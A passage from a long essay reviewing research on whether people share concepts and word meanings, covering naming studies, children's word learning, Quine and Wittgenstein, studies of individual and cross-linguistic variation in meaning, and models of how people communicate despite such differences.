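The listener does worse with the lexicons in the table. When the speaker means concept 4, she says "B", and he considers only 3 and 5, so he is certain to be wrong. He is also certain to be wrong when she means 5. For the other six concepts he still has an even chance, so overall he finds the right one 6/8 × 1/2 = 37.5% of the time.

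In this example, the shortage of words lowers the success rate from 100% to 50%, while disagreement about what the words mean lowers it by only another 12.5 percentage points. Two people who agreed on what every word meant would still fail half the time, unless the context helped.

The disagreement would also be easy to miss, since the two people use the same word for six of the eight concepts. Mutual information wouldn't reveal it either, because the speaker's words still carry two bits of information about her concept. The listener misunderstands her because he decodes her words with his own lexicon.

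### Jars, bottles and similarity

The two people in the example have identical concepts, and all their trouble comes from words. Barbara Malt and colleagues looked for a real case of this kind in *Knowing versus Naming* (1999). They showed photographs of 60 household containers to speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese, who named the containers and sorted them into piles by physical similarity, function or overall similarity. For each pair of containers, the researchers could compare how often speakers of each language gave both the same name and how often they put both in the same pile.

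The names differed considerably. The most common Chinese name, *ping*, covered most of the things that English speakers divided between "jar" and "bottle". Judgements of similarity correlated much more strongly across the three languages than names did. Names for seats also differ: in English they depend on whether the seat holds one person (a chair) or several (a sofa), and in Chinese on whether it is hard or upholstered.

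People can agree on how similar things are but group them differently when naming them. Suppose there are six jars, each one inch taller than the last, and everyone agrees on how alike any two of them are. One language has a word for the two shortest jars and another for the remaining four. A second language has a word for the four shortest and another for the remaining two. Of the 15 possible pairs of jars, each language uses the same word for both jars in seven, but only three pairs share a word in both languages. Across all 15 pairs, the correlation between the two naming patterns is −0.07, although the correlation between the similarity judgements is 1.

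So when two groups name things differently, we can't infer that they see different similarities. Nor can we infer that Malt's participants had all the same concepts. Someone can see exactly how alike two containers are and still need to know whether both count as jars, perhaps because a recipe calls for one. If *jar* is a concept, English speakers had it, but the similarity judgements don't show whether Chinese speakers did. The participants also lived among containers made for much the same purposes, which may partly explain why their judgements agreed.

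This complicates the natural abstraction hypothesis's claim that people's everyday concepts are natural summaries. A researcher who treated "bottle" and *ping* as rival concepts would find little agreement between people, while one who compared people's judgments of similarity would find a great deal. Dictionary definitions alone could not settle how far people's concepts agree.

### What children can attach words to

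Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless think that words reveal something about concepts. In their example, Carol, telling a story to Alice and Bob, says that the fox jumped. Alice and Bob each update their own model of what is happening, so the words must somehow select a variable in Alice's head and a matching one in Bob's. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) asks which variables a word could select.

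Children often learn roughly what a word means from a handful of examples, or even one. Suppose a child sees the world as pictures made of black and white dots, and a word could stand for any set of those pictures. With two dots, there are four possible pictures. A word could include or exclude each of them, which gives 16 possible meanings, and the child would have to hear whether the word applied to each of the four pictures to be sure which meaning was right. With ten dots, she would need 1,024 pictures. With a million dots, she would need 2^1,000,000, a number with more than 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the known universe has about 80 digits.

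Children can learn a word from only a few examples, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that there can't be many meanings for them to choose from. They suggest that children first sort what they see into clusters and then attach words to the clusters. If a child has already sorted some flowers into three groups, there are only six ways to match three words to them, and about one named flower from each group is enough to settle which is right.

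Alice and Bob also need to have similar clusters. To test whether they might, Wentworth and Lorell ran a standard clustering program twice on measurements of about 150 irises, with different starting conditions. The groups it found had an entropy of 1.57 bits, about the same as three equally common groups. Knowing a flower's group in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its group in the other. The theory of natural latents allowed up to 0.37 or 0.44 bits, depending on which run was used to predict the other. These limits ignore slight differences between the two runs' predictions about new flowers.

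This demonstrates the method more than it supports convergence, because both runs used the same program, the same flowers and the same four measurements (petal and sepal length and width). Two real people might notice different features of a flower, and Wentworth and Lorell say they don't yet know where a shared choice of features would come from. They also sketch an account of words for rigid objects, in which nouns such as "teacup" refer to clusters of shapes and verbs refer to clusters of movements, such as falling freely. They admit that the account has large gaps and doesn't cover adjectives. It also wouldn't explain nouns such as "aunt", because aunts don't share a distinctive shape.

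### Few candidates or shared expectations

One objection to the argument is that there could be countless possible meanings, as long as children and adults expect the same ones. Two people trying to name the same number without consulting each other may both say "one", although there are infinitely many numbers. A child needs about log₂(1/p) bits of information to settle on a meaning that she gives a prior probability of p. If she thinks a word has a one-in-eight chance of meaning *rabbit*, she needs about three bits, however many improbable alternatives there are. So the argument shows only that few meanings can be *likely* from the start.

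In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) explain how learners could combine such expectations with examples, and they test their account on adults and children. Suppose a child thinks a new word, "fep", is ten times as likely to mean *dog* as *Labrador*, and one dog in ten in her town is a Labrador. She then hears an adult call a Labrador a "fep". If "fep" means *dog* and the adult picks dogs at random, each example has only a one-in-ten chance of being a Labrador. After one Labrador, the two meanings are therefore equally likely. After two, *Labrador* is ten times as likely as *dog*, and after three, a hundred times. Three examples are enough only because she already considered meanings like *Labrador or teapot*, which also fit the examples, very unlikely.

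A child may also learn more from each example than whether a word applies to what she sees. In *Précis of How Children Learn the Meanings of Words*, Bloom (2001) argues that children learn words using grammar and their understanding of other people's minds, as well as their ability to form concepts. In English, "a fep" is probably a thing and "fepping" is probably an activity. If an adult says a new word while looking at a dog, the word probably isn't about the fence behind it.

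The objection changes what fast learning is evidence for. If the world has only a few good categories, a learner with a very different brain should also expect them. But if children's expectations come from the human brain, or from growing up with people, an alien might need thousands of examples to learn "fep". Children's fast learning fits both explanations because they share their teachers' biology and much of their surroundings.

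Quine raised a harder problem in 1960. A linguist is studying an unfamiliar language when a rabbit runs past, and a native speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might mean "undetached rabbit parts", or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Seeing more rabbits won't help her decide, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts. She could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but first she would have to know which native expression means "the same", and the meaning of that expression is open to the same kind of doubt.

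The child with the dots could in principle reach the right answer by seeing enough pictures, but more observations would not help Quine's linguist, because her candidate meanings apply on exactly the same occasions. For the same reason, the ambiguity is fairly harmless to Wentworth and Lorell. If one variable records whether a rabbit is present and another records whether undetached rabbit parts are present, each determines the other, so their theory treats the two as equivalent. People who differed only in this way would make the same predictions about rabbits. Someone who thinks there is more to concepts than this could reasonably say that the theory leaves out part of Quine's question.

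### The argument from Wittgenstein

Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a word's meaning depends on how people use it. He compared speaking to taking part in games, each with its own purposes and customs. *Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* uses this idea to argue against Wentworth. GPT-4 wrote the essay as an experiment, with guidance from Chris Leong. The essay argues that the activities that give words their meaning vary between cultures and change over time, so we shouldn't expect different minds to settle on one fixed set of abstractions. "Family", for instance, may mean parents and children in one place and a large network of relatives in another, and "success" may mean wealth or service to the community.

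Wentworth replied that the hypothesis is about concepts, and that words don't match concepts one to one. The same word can point to different natural abstractions in different contexts, and looking at what people attach words to is only a useful way to search for those abstractions.

This reply answers the argument as stated in the essay. Both concepts of a family could be natural, just as opening a bottle and opening a washing machine could be. But the reply also weakens language as evidence for Wentworth's view. He can't dismiss words when their meanings vary and rely on them when children learn them quickly, unless he holds that each *use* of a word refers to a natural abstraction. That is a stronger claim, and the tiredness Mary has in mind at the museum is a hard case for it.

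A follower of Wittgenstein could also accept the distinction and say that people's activities determine which concepts they form, as well as which words they use. This is close to Harwood's argument from goals. For example, a thermostat needs only the air temperature, while Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, needs each molecule's speed.

Some commenters took positions in between. One thought that a weak form of the hypothesis is probably true, because most systems share purposes such as continuing to exist. Another expected convergence on most concepts but not on moral ones. Someone replied that the world might limit which norms are available without determining which ones anyone adopts.

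Wittgenstein also asked what makes one continuation of a series correct. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 with 14. But the rule

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)(n − 6)

gives the same first six numbers and then 734. Any explanation of which rule was intended can itself be misunderstood, and on one reading Wittgenstein concluded that people learn to go on in the same way through training. A defender of natural abstractions would say that "add two" is simpler for almost any mind. As with children's words, the agreement between people doesn't show which of them is right.

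Another commenter suggested that convergence might be a matter of degree. This commenter often has thoughts that no word fits, so they choose the nearest expression, and sometimes they can't find even a vague one. People often misunderstand one another but still communicate a great deal, which suggests that their concepts are similar but not identical.

That is plausible, but a missing word doesn't by itself show that concepts differ. The two people with eight concepts misunderstood each other most of the time even though their concepts were identical. People may misunderstand each other because they lack words, use words differently, or have different concepts, and only the last counts against convergence. One way to check whether people share a concept is to point to examples instead of describing it. If you can't describe your friend's mood to her brother, you can point it out the next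 time she's in it and see whether he recognises it the time after that.

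## How far word meanings agree between speakers and between languages

*How much do we agree on what words mean?* (Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2022) reports that when people were asked whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale, 44% chose the whale. Those people expected 75% of others to agree with them. Presumably everyone who answered would have used "seal" for the same animals, but they still disagreed on a simple question about seals, and many of them didn't realise it.

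### Ten animals and ten politicians

The question about the seal comes from an experiment in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which tried to count the versions of a common concept among speakers of one language. The researchers recruited 1,799 people online in the United States. Half answered questions about ten animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale), and half about ten politicians, including Abraham Lincoln, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Each person was given one target, such as "finch", and saw all 36 possible pairs of the other nine names. For each pair, they chose which of the two was more like the target and guessed how many people in 100 would agree. Every pair appeared twice so that the researchers could check whether people answered consistently.

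About 90 people answered for each target. Marti and colleagues sorted them into groups that answered alike, and treated each group as having its own version of the concept. They didn't fix the number of groups in advance. Their method, called the Chinese restaurant process, treats the groups as tables in a restaurant that people enter one at a time. Each newcomer joins a table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, but always has some chance of starting a new one. The tenth person, for example, starts a new table with a probability of one in ten. These rules give every seating plan a starting probability, which then rises or falls depending on how alike the people at each table answered. Seating everyone together is a simple plan but fits varied answers badly, while giving all ninety people their own tables fits the answers perfectly but doesn't show who shares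 a concept.

With 90 people, this rule would produce about five tables on average before anyone had answered a question, so it is less biased towards agreement than it may seem. But the answers evidently matter more than the rule, since Marti and colleagues got similar numbers from a rule that favours far more tables.

| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Groups per name, from judgements of similarity | 5–13 | 9–19 |
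| Groups per name, from questions about features | 6–11 | 6–16 |
| Chance that two people are in the same group | 14–70% | 13–33% |

The figures for features come from a second experiment. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and a thousand others answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues compared the number of groups for each name in the two experiments and got a cosine similarity of 0.92, which they consider high. But cosine similarity tends to be high for any two lists of positive numbers. Two unrelated lists, each with an average of ten and a standard deviation of three, would also score about 0.92. The second experiment therefore confirms that people vary, but this score doesn't show that the same names vary most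 in both experiments.

Some versions of a concept may be too rare to turn up among 90 people. To estimate how many they had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. If many species turned up only once, others probably didn't turn up at all. The simplest version of the formula adds

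(n − 1)/n × f₁² / (2f₂)

to the number of groups found, where n is the number of people, f₁ the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 90 people form ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the formula adds about four. With a refined version of it, Marti and colleagues estimated that at least ten to thirty versions exist even for common nouns.

The number of versions is a poor guide to how often people disagree. If 90 people form ten equal groups, two people chosen at random have about a 10% chance of being in the same group. If instead 72 are in one group and the other 18 form nine pairs, there are still ten groups, but the chance is 64%. The last row of the table is therefore more informative than the first two.

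Celeste Kidd, who worked on the study, put the chance for "penguin" at "around 12 percent" in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*. The text of the paper gives no separate figure for penguins, and 12% is slightly below its range for animals, which starts at 14%. People mostly agreed about eagles, according to Scientific Frontline's *I say dog, you say chicken?* (2023).

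### Do people overestimate agreement?

Participants usually guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with them. Their guesses hardly changed with the actual level of agreement unless it was above about 80%. Even when almost nobody else had given the same answer, most participants thought they were in the majority. Marti and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how widely others share their concepts.

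People in a minority clearly overestimate how many others agree with them, but people on average may not. Suppose a question splits people 80 to 20 and everyone expects 67% of people to agree with them. The minority's guess is 47 percentage points too high, and the majority's is 13 points too low. The average true agreement is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, so the average guess is almost exactly right, even though people have no sense of which of their answers are unusual.

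Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across names. They take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree, and press coverage repeated the claim. But these figures can't be simple rates of matching answers. Each question had only two possible answers, so two people would match about half the time even if people split evenly on every question, and no name could score as low as 33%. The figures may be correlations, or they may include a correction for chance. If 50% means halfway between chance and perfect agreement, two people would give the same answer about 75% of the time, and a guess of two thirds would be slightly too low on average.

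### Different concepts or different beliefs

Carelessness doesn't explain the groups. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, and Marti and colleagues designed their method to allow for this much inconsistency. If everyone had shared one concept and only slipped occasionally, the method should have found one group. However, the question was repeated in the same session, so people may have remembered their first answer, and some of the differences might disappear after a month. In a related study, *Individual differences in word senses* (2022), people sorted sentences by how a word was used in each. Average agreement over 24 tasks fell short of an established threshold and changed only trivially between two rounds of testing. This shows that the amount of disagreement was stable, but not that each person kept sorting the same way.

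It is less clear that the groups have different concepts. The politicians are a good test because everyone who answered about Joe Biden presumably had the same man in mind, but they disagreed about what he is like or which of his features matter most. The method finds more "concepts" for politicians than for animals, so it must be counting differences in belief and emphasis, at least in part.

The same could be true of penguins. Participants in the experiments didn't have to pick out the penguins from a set of birds, but they would probably all have picked the same ones. Kidd gives the example that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they have never lifted one. Most would probably change their answer if they were told what a penguin weighs, which suggests that their beliefs differ. They might still disagree about what counts as "heavy", and Marti and colleagues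 accept that their participants may have understood the adjectives differently.

They can reply that on some theories a concept is partly made up of its connections with features and other concepts, so people who make different connections have different concepts. These connections also affect what people expect. If a newspaper reports a new disease in seals, someone who sees seals as similar to whales may worry about whales, while someone who groups them with penguins may worry about penguins. The experiments are good evidence that people's similarity structures differ in this way, but they provide very little evidence about extension, the set of things people would call a seal.

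Other research has found that people differ in what they apply the same word to. *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) describes a study of an American tobacco survey question that asks whether a person has smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life. About half of the people questioned were thinking only of puffs they had inhaled. Only finished cigarettes counted for 23%, while 54% counted a cigarette after a single puff. Facts about cigarettes would not settle these disagreements, but the survey's designers could settle them by saying what they wanted people to count. Across the 37 concepts in the study, only 51% of people accepted the majority interpretation.

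### What lies behind the variation

Duan and Lupyan suspected that many differences in similarity judgements arise because some people compare animals mainly by biological kind, and others by where the animals live or how they are connected. Participants in their first experiment answered 150 questions that required choosing between these approaches, such as whether a lamb is more like a rat, which is also a mammal, or a rooster, which also lives on a farm. Most people relied strongly on biological kind, while a smaller group relied on it much less. Duan and Lupyan counted about a third of people as following neither approach consistently.

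In a second experiment, 80 people also compared manufactured things. They judged, for example, whether a train is more like a motorcycle, which is another vehicle, or a platform. People who favoured matches of the same kind for animals also tended to favour them for manufactured things. The correlation was 0.33, so one measure accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. A general habit of comparison explains some of the disagreement, but most of it must come from other sources, including measurement error.

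To the extent that the habit is general, it would be odd to call it a difference in the concept *seal*. Two people may know all the same facts about seals but interpret "similar" as referring to different ones.

A general habit would also make the number of groups less meaningful. If people differed only in how much weight they give to habitat, their answers would switch from kind to habitat one question at a time as that weight increased. People at opposite ends of the range would answer very differently, so the clustering method would probably divide the range into several groups even though it has no gaps. The ten to thirty versions of a concept may therefore not be the separate options that Wentworth expects.

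To find out whether these habits matter outside similarity tests, Duan and Lupyan had 48 people write three clues for each of 20 words, such as "bird", "beak" and "scavenger" for "vulture". Another 154 people tried to guess the words, and did better when their habit of comparison was close to the clue-writer's. The effect was small, with a confidence interval that reached zero, and it appeared only when the researchers measured the habit with artefacts.

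People can also share a concept but disagree about cases near its edge. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tried to separate this from differences in the concept itself. They asked 253 people to adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Each person changed one feature, such as the curve of the mouth, and passed the face on. Another 684 people rated the resulting faces for six emotions. As expected, the raters disagreed more about whether ambiguous faces expressed something positive or negative than about whether happy or sad faces did. But they also disagreed more about how happy the happy faces were than about how happy the ambiguous ones were.

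Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people have different concepts of happiness, since the happy faces weren't borderline cases. The difference may be fairly slight, because people agreed more that "sad" was the wrong label for a happy face than on how well "happy" fitted it. Their ratings of how sad a happy face looked had a standard deviation of 0.46, compared with 0.59 for how happy it looked. People also seem to have rated each face only once, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from each person's own inconsistency.

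### Concrete and abstract words

*Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (Wang and Bi, 2021) compared how 20 adults understood 90 concrete and abstract words, using ratings of how the words relate to one another and recordings of brain activity. Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90* describes the words as Chinese nouns for physical objects, social and emotional concepts, and logical concepts such as "relationship" and "effect". People differed more about the abstract words. Even for concrete words, however, Lupyan and colleagues report that the correlation between two people's ratings rarely exceeded 0.5. The sample was small, but other measures that Lupyan and colleagues collected also showed more agreement about concrete words.

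One explanation is that people learn concrete and abstract words differently. A child who hears the word "book" can often see a book at the same time. *The body and the fading away of abstract concepts and words* suggests that learners may have to depend more on language for abstract words. Two people who learned "freedom" mostly from what others said may have heard it in quite different sentences. *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words* adds that the meanings of abstract words vary more with context.

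Pointing also helps people correct one another. In Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words*, the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer says that two people who disagree about the colour of a penguin can look at one, but they can't look at "fairness". He adds that people fill abstract words with their own meanings, which can become part of their identity and be hard to change.

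Some disagreement about abstract words may concern only which sense comes to mind first. When Lupyan's group asked people to choose among meanings of "pressure", 35% chose physical ones, such as a force on an object, and 65% chose social ones, such as manipulating someone's actions. Most English speakers surely have both concepts, since they can talk about tyre pressure and peer pressure. A test that presents the word without context can therefore make people who share the same concepts appear to disagree.

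People can agree about which concrete words are alike even if those words affect their brains differently, just as two neural networks can arrange colours similarly with different units. Botch and Finn (2024) scanned people while they listened to four stories, and looked for the pattern of brain activity that went with how concrete the language was. Each person's pattern was much the same from story to story, but fairly distinctive to that person.

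### A thousand meanings in 41 languages

If words simply label divisions that everyone perceives in the world, then words that translate each other should mean nearly the same thing. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) tested this in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, using 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Asking bilingual speakers about that many words would have been impractical, so they used text. In each language, a program turned every word into a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. They then took a word's nearest neighbours in one language, found their translations in another, and checked whether the word's translation was similarly close to them. For example, the Italian word "impressionato" is more negative than its English translation, "impressed", so we would expect it to be further from words of praise.

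Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best in meaning across languages, much better than words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts. Languages also matched better if their speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures, or if the languages were historically related. Neighbouring peoples often have similar cultures and related languages, so the separate effects are hard to measure.

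Words for animals and plants matched less well across languages than words for numbers, although animals and plants are the usual examples of categories that exist independently of people. Thompson and colleagues point out that the best-matching domains have a lot of internal structure. "Seven" comes between "six" and "eight" in any language that has the three words, so its closest neighbours are likely to be the same in all of them. Nothing comparable fixes the neighbours of "dog". The word may often appear with "sheep" in a country of shepherds and with "leash" in a country of city dwellers, although both peoples call the same animals dogs.

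Family words that match well can also differ in which relatives they cover. Some languages have separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, where English has only "uncle". All three words would probably appear near the words for aunts and cousins, so the method would count both of the separate words as good matches for "uncle".

### Similar clusters, different connections

In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) compared whole vocabularies across 35 languages from 11 families (595 pairs). They used Wikipedia in each language and 38,500 short essays by learners of English who were native speakers of those languages. The essays were all in English and answered the same 28 questions, so comparing them didn't depend on translation.

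The researchers compared languages by correlating the distances between words, as with the five animals on a line. They also sorted words into clusters of related meanings, such as food or parts of the body. Distances between words in the same cluster matched better across languages than distances between words in different clusters. For example, two languages might have similar distances among musical words and among religious words, but differ in how close the musical words are to the religious ones. Similarly, separately trained neural networks tend to match better in which things are close neighbours than in the exact distances between them.

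The difference was consistent but small. In the essays, the average correlation was 0.058 higher within clusters than between them, and it was higher in all 595 language pairs. (Lewis and colleagues don't report this last result directly, but it follows from their test statistic, which has the largest possible value.) In Wikipedia, the difference was 0.038 and slightly less consistent. The difference grew when they divided the words into more clusters, up to 250. These results support the claim that languages differ more in how clusters relate to each other than in how words relate within a cluster, but "global variability" suggests a sharper contrast than 0.04 or 0.06.

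Lewis and colleagues conclude that people who write well in a second language may still think with a "semantic accent" from their first. Essays by people with the same native language were more alike than essays by people with different ones. Similarity was measured using the angle between vectors representing the essays, and the gap was smaller for essays with high marks (0.016) than for those with low marks (0.020).

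Lewis and colleagues also studied 10,000 Wikipedia words, which they divided into ten equal groups from the most abstract to the most concrete. The more concrete the group, the better its distances matched across languages, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the essays. These correlations are between averages for ten groups, which hide a lot of variation between words. Lewis and colleagues accept that concreteness explains only part of the difference between languages.

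Even basic concrete words varied in meaning between languages. Lewis and colleagues studied 22 of them, including "water" and "sun", and found that 20 had more similar meanings in languages whose speakers lived closer together. Differences in climate accounted for some of the variation in six of the words.

Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between concreteness and agreement. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the older study's choice of words, which came from 21 domains, and to its method, which compared each word with only its 100 nearest neighbours. Number words are one likely reason. They are quite abstract but match very well, so a study with many of them would find less of an advantage for concrete words. The disagreement isn't fully resolved, because when Lewis and colleagues repeated the older analysis, they reported a small *negative* relationship, which would mean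 that concrete words matched slightly worse. Either the wording is a slip or the result depends on how one measures a match.

### Word use and thought

Text-based studies compare how people use words, which can differ even between people who think alike. In English, "bank" appears in sentences about money and about rivers, so a program will place it somewhere between the two topics. If another language has a separate word for each meaning, neither word will be in the same place as "bank", although speakers of both languages have both concepts. Lewis and colleagues think such accidents of vocabulary may eventually affect which ideas people associate, but they can't tell from their data whether this happens.

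Distances between words in these programs correlate strongly, but not perfectly, with people's judgements of similarity. They also depend on what people choose to write about. Two languages could look alike because their encyclopaedias cover the same subjects, or different because their speakers write about different parts of the world, even if they understand it in the same way. Wikipedia and examination essays are both formal, and Lewis and colleagues had no comparable fiction or conversation.

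Comparisons between languages also average out the differences between individuals. *Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts and Future Research Directions* raises a similar problem with published word ratings, which average over many people. If two people's judgements correlate at 0.5 because half of the variation is personal, the averages of two groups of a thousand people will still correlate at almost 1. We therefore can't tell whether word meanings differ more between people or between languages by comparing a correlation between two people with a correlation between two languages.

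### Which concepts agree best

A safer comparison is which kinds of word agree best in each case. The meanings of concrete words agreed more than those of abstract words, both between individuals and, in Lewis and colleagues' study, between languages. The obvious explanation is that people have similar senses and can see or touch the same things. This should make them agree about which animals are seals, but it does much less to settle whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale. A seal shares features with both, and looking at it more closely won't show which features should count.

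Agreement about numbers needs a different explanation, since nobody can see seven without seeing seven of something. Counting is a shared practice with strict rules, and people who use "seven" wrongly are soon corrected. The rules are also much the same everywhere, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict for arithmetic. No comparable study has measured how far individuals agree about numbers, but they seem unlikely to split into ten groups over whether seven is closer to eight or to eighty.

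Professional experience can also lead people to mean different things by the same word. De Meyer runs workshops on climate change for economists and climate scientists, and asks them how far they think risk can be quantified and what a "conservative" estimate of it would be. Economists spend much of their careers calculating risks, so for them a risk is by definition quantifiable. To climate scientists, risk means the harmful consequences of climate change, many of which nobody can calculate. When De Meyer plotted the answers, the two professions fell in opposite corners of the graph, with no overlap. Within each profession, people agreed fairly closely on the meaning of "risk", even though it is an abstract word.

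It also doesn't seem to matter much whether people invented the thing a word refers to. Societies decide who counts as family, at least in part, yet family words matched across languages better than words for natural kinds. Family words form a system that people use every day and that affects who inherits a house or whom one may marry, so a mistake about who is whose aunt is likely to be noticed. By contrast, two people can disagree for years about whether a politician is interesting, or what "fairness" requires, without anything showing that either is using the word wrongly.

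## How people communicate when their concepts differ

One person may think of seals as close to whales and another as close to penguins, yet the two can visit a zoo together without trouble. Lupyan and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why conversation seems to work even though people differ so much in what they mean by words. The differences may matter only in special situations, people may quickly correct misunderstandings or allow for them, or serious misunderstandings may be more common than people realise. Different explanations could be true of different conversations.

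### Telling two things apart

When someone at the zoo says "look at the seal," the listener only has to attend to the seal rather than the keeper or the bucket of fish. Any concept that covers the seal but not the keeper or the bucket is good enough for this.

The two people with eight concepts and four words show how much context helps. The speaker calls concept 4 "B" and concept 5 "C", while the listener does the reverse, and they agree on the rest. Without any context, he found the right concept 37.5% of the time. Now suppose he sees two things, the one she means and another chosen at random from the remaining seven. He picks the one that fits her word in his own lexicon, and guesses if both or neither fit.

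For six of the eight concepts, he has to guess only when the distractor also fits the word. This happens one time in seven, so he succeeds 13 times in 14. When she means 4 or 5, he succeeds only 5 times in 14. Two of the seven possible distractors fit her word in his lexicon, so he picks the wrong thing, and with the other five he has to guess. His success rate over all eight concepts is 79%, and it would be 93% if their lexicons matched.

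Some of the improvement is due to chance, since a blind guess is right half the time with two options but only one time in eight with eight. But chance also helps in real conversations, where the situation has usually ruled out most of what a word could refer to before anyone speaks.

### What the speaker would have said instead

A listener can also consider what the speaker chose not to say. Suppose there are two birds on a rock, a penguin and one that neither person can name, and the speaker says, "Look at the bird." The word fits both, but she would probably have said "penguin" if she had meant the penguin, so the listener can guess that she means the other bird.

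The rational speech act model expresses this reasoning as a formula. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *From Partners to Populations*, start from an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who chooses at random among the things in view that a word fits. A speaker who wants to refer to a thing then chooses her word with probability

P(word | thing) ∝ exp{α · [(1 − w) · log L₀(thing | word) − w · cost(word)]}.

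The first term in the square brackets increases with the probability that the literal listener picks the right thing, and the second penalises long expressions. w sets how much the speaker cares about brevity, and α sets how reliably she chooses the best word. A real listener uses Bayes' rule to infer what this speaker means, so P(thing | word) is proportional to P(thing) × P(word | thing).

For the two birds, let w be 0 and α be 1, and suppose the only words available are "bird" and "penguin". The literal listener would find the penguin with certainty from "penguin" and half the time from "bird", so a speaker who means the penguin says "bird" one time in three. A speaker who means the other bird always says "bird". If he had no reason to expect either bird, the probability that she means the one without a name is

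1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4,

compared with 1/2 for someone who considers only which birds the word fits. With a more careful speaker (α = 2), it is 5/6.

This calculation still assumes that both people apply "bird" and "penguin" to the same things, so Hawkins and colleagues let each person be uncertain about the other's lexicon. In the eight-concept example, suppose the listener knows that people differ over 4 and 5. He thinks the speaker probably uses the words as he does but may have these two swapped. When she says "B" and he sees 4 and 7, neither fits in his own lexicon. But she might call 4 "B" and would never call 7 "B", so he picks 4. This reasoning raises his success rate from 79% to 89% without his asking any questions. If their lexicons did match, he would still succeed 93% of the time, the same as without this caution.

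### Do people expect others to differ?

Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Shades of confusion*, tested whether people have this kind of uncertainty, using colours as the signals. They used 200 words, from concrete ones such as "lemon" to abstract ones such as "fairness". Each person saw 40 of the words and, for each, picked the colour they most associated with it from a set of 88. They then went through the same 40 words again and estimated how widely others would share each choice. The analysis covered 485 people.

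Nearly everyone associates lemons with the same colour, but people choose many different colours for fairness. The more people disagreed with one another about a word's colour, the more their own answers changed when they were asked again (r = 0.81). Murthy and colleagues infer that each person associates fairness with a range of colours, some more likely than others, rather than one fixed colour. Two answers from the same person were still more alike than answers from two different people, so the ranges must differ somewhat between people.

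People's estimates of how many others would agree rose and fell with the true level of agreement (r = 0.88). This correlation compares averages for whole words, so it can be consistent with Marti and colleagues' finding that participants guessed about two thirds of people agreed with them, almost regardless of how many did. A person may know that people disagree about the colour of fairness without knowing that her own choice of orange is unusual. The estimates could also be too high overall without affecting the correlation. People therefore seem to know which words others may understand differently, and a listener needs to know this to be cautious with the right words.

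In a second experiment, 107 pairs of people played a game with these colours. Both players saw the same four words, and the speaker had to convey one of them by sending a single colour. The listener guessed the word, and then each player found out what the other had meant or guessed. They played six rounds and swapped roles after each. Every pair had one set of four words with widely shared colours and one set without.

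| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared colours | 67% | 91% |
| Varied colours | 54% | 78% |

A random guess would be right 25% of the time. First-round success above that rate had to come from associations the players already shared and from reasoning about which colour would best separate the four words. The later improvement came mostly from what the players learned about each other. They improved as much on the varied words as on the others, but they had started out worse on them, and the gap was still 13 percentage points after six rounds.

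The players' own associations changed too. After the game, partners chose more similar colours for the words they had played with, but not for words they saw only before and after the game. The player who spoke second shifted more than the one who spoke first, and ended up closer to their partner's original colour than to their own. The first speaker has only their own associations to go on, while the second has already seen the first speaker's.

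If two players settle on teal for fairness, they have a signal that works, but they may still disagree completely about what is fair. The game rewarded them only for agreeing which colour goes with which word.

### Names that last for a conversation

People also settle on temporary signals when they use words. In a typical experiment, one person repeatedly describes a set of odd shapes so that a partner can pick them out. At first she might call one "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". After three to six repetitions, she may just say "martini". According to Hawkins and colleagues, people who overhear the short versions without having heard the long ones often can't understand them.

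In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark studied how people name objects in conversation. Two people in the same conversation tend to use the same term for an object, but people in different conversations often choose different ones. In one of their studies, the chance that two conversations would use the same term for the same ordinary object was only 10%. Brennan and Clark argued that a speaker's choice of term depends on earlier choices as well as the current situation. When two people accept a name, they make a temporary agreement about how to think of the object, which Brennan and Clark called a conceptual pact. For example, a speaker might say "the loafer" to pick out one of several shoes. Once the others are gone, "the shoe" would be enough, but the pact gives her a reason to keep saying "the loafer".

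A pact is a modest kind of convergence. Two people who call a shape "the martini" have agreed to see it as a glass for the moment, though either could just as easily have seen it as a dancer. Their agreement is evidence that both can see it as a glass, which requires some concept of a glass.

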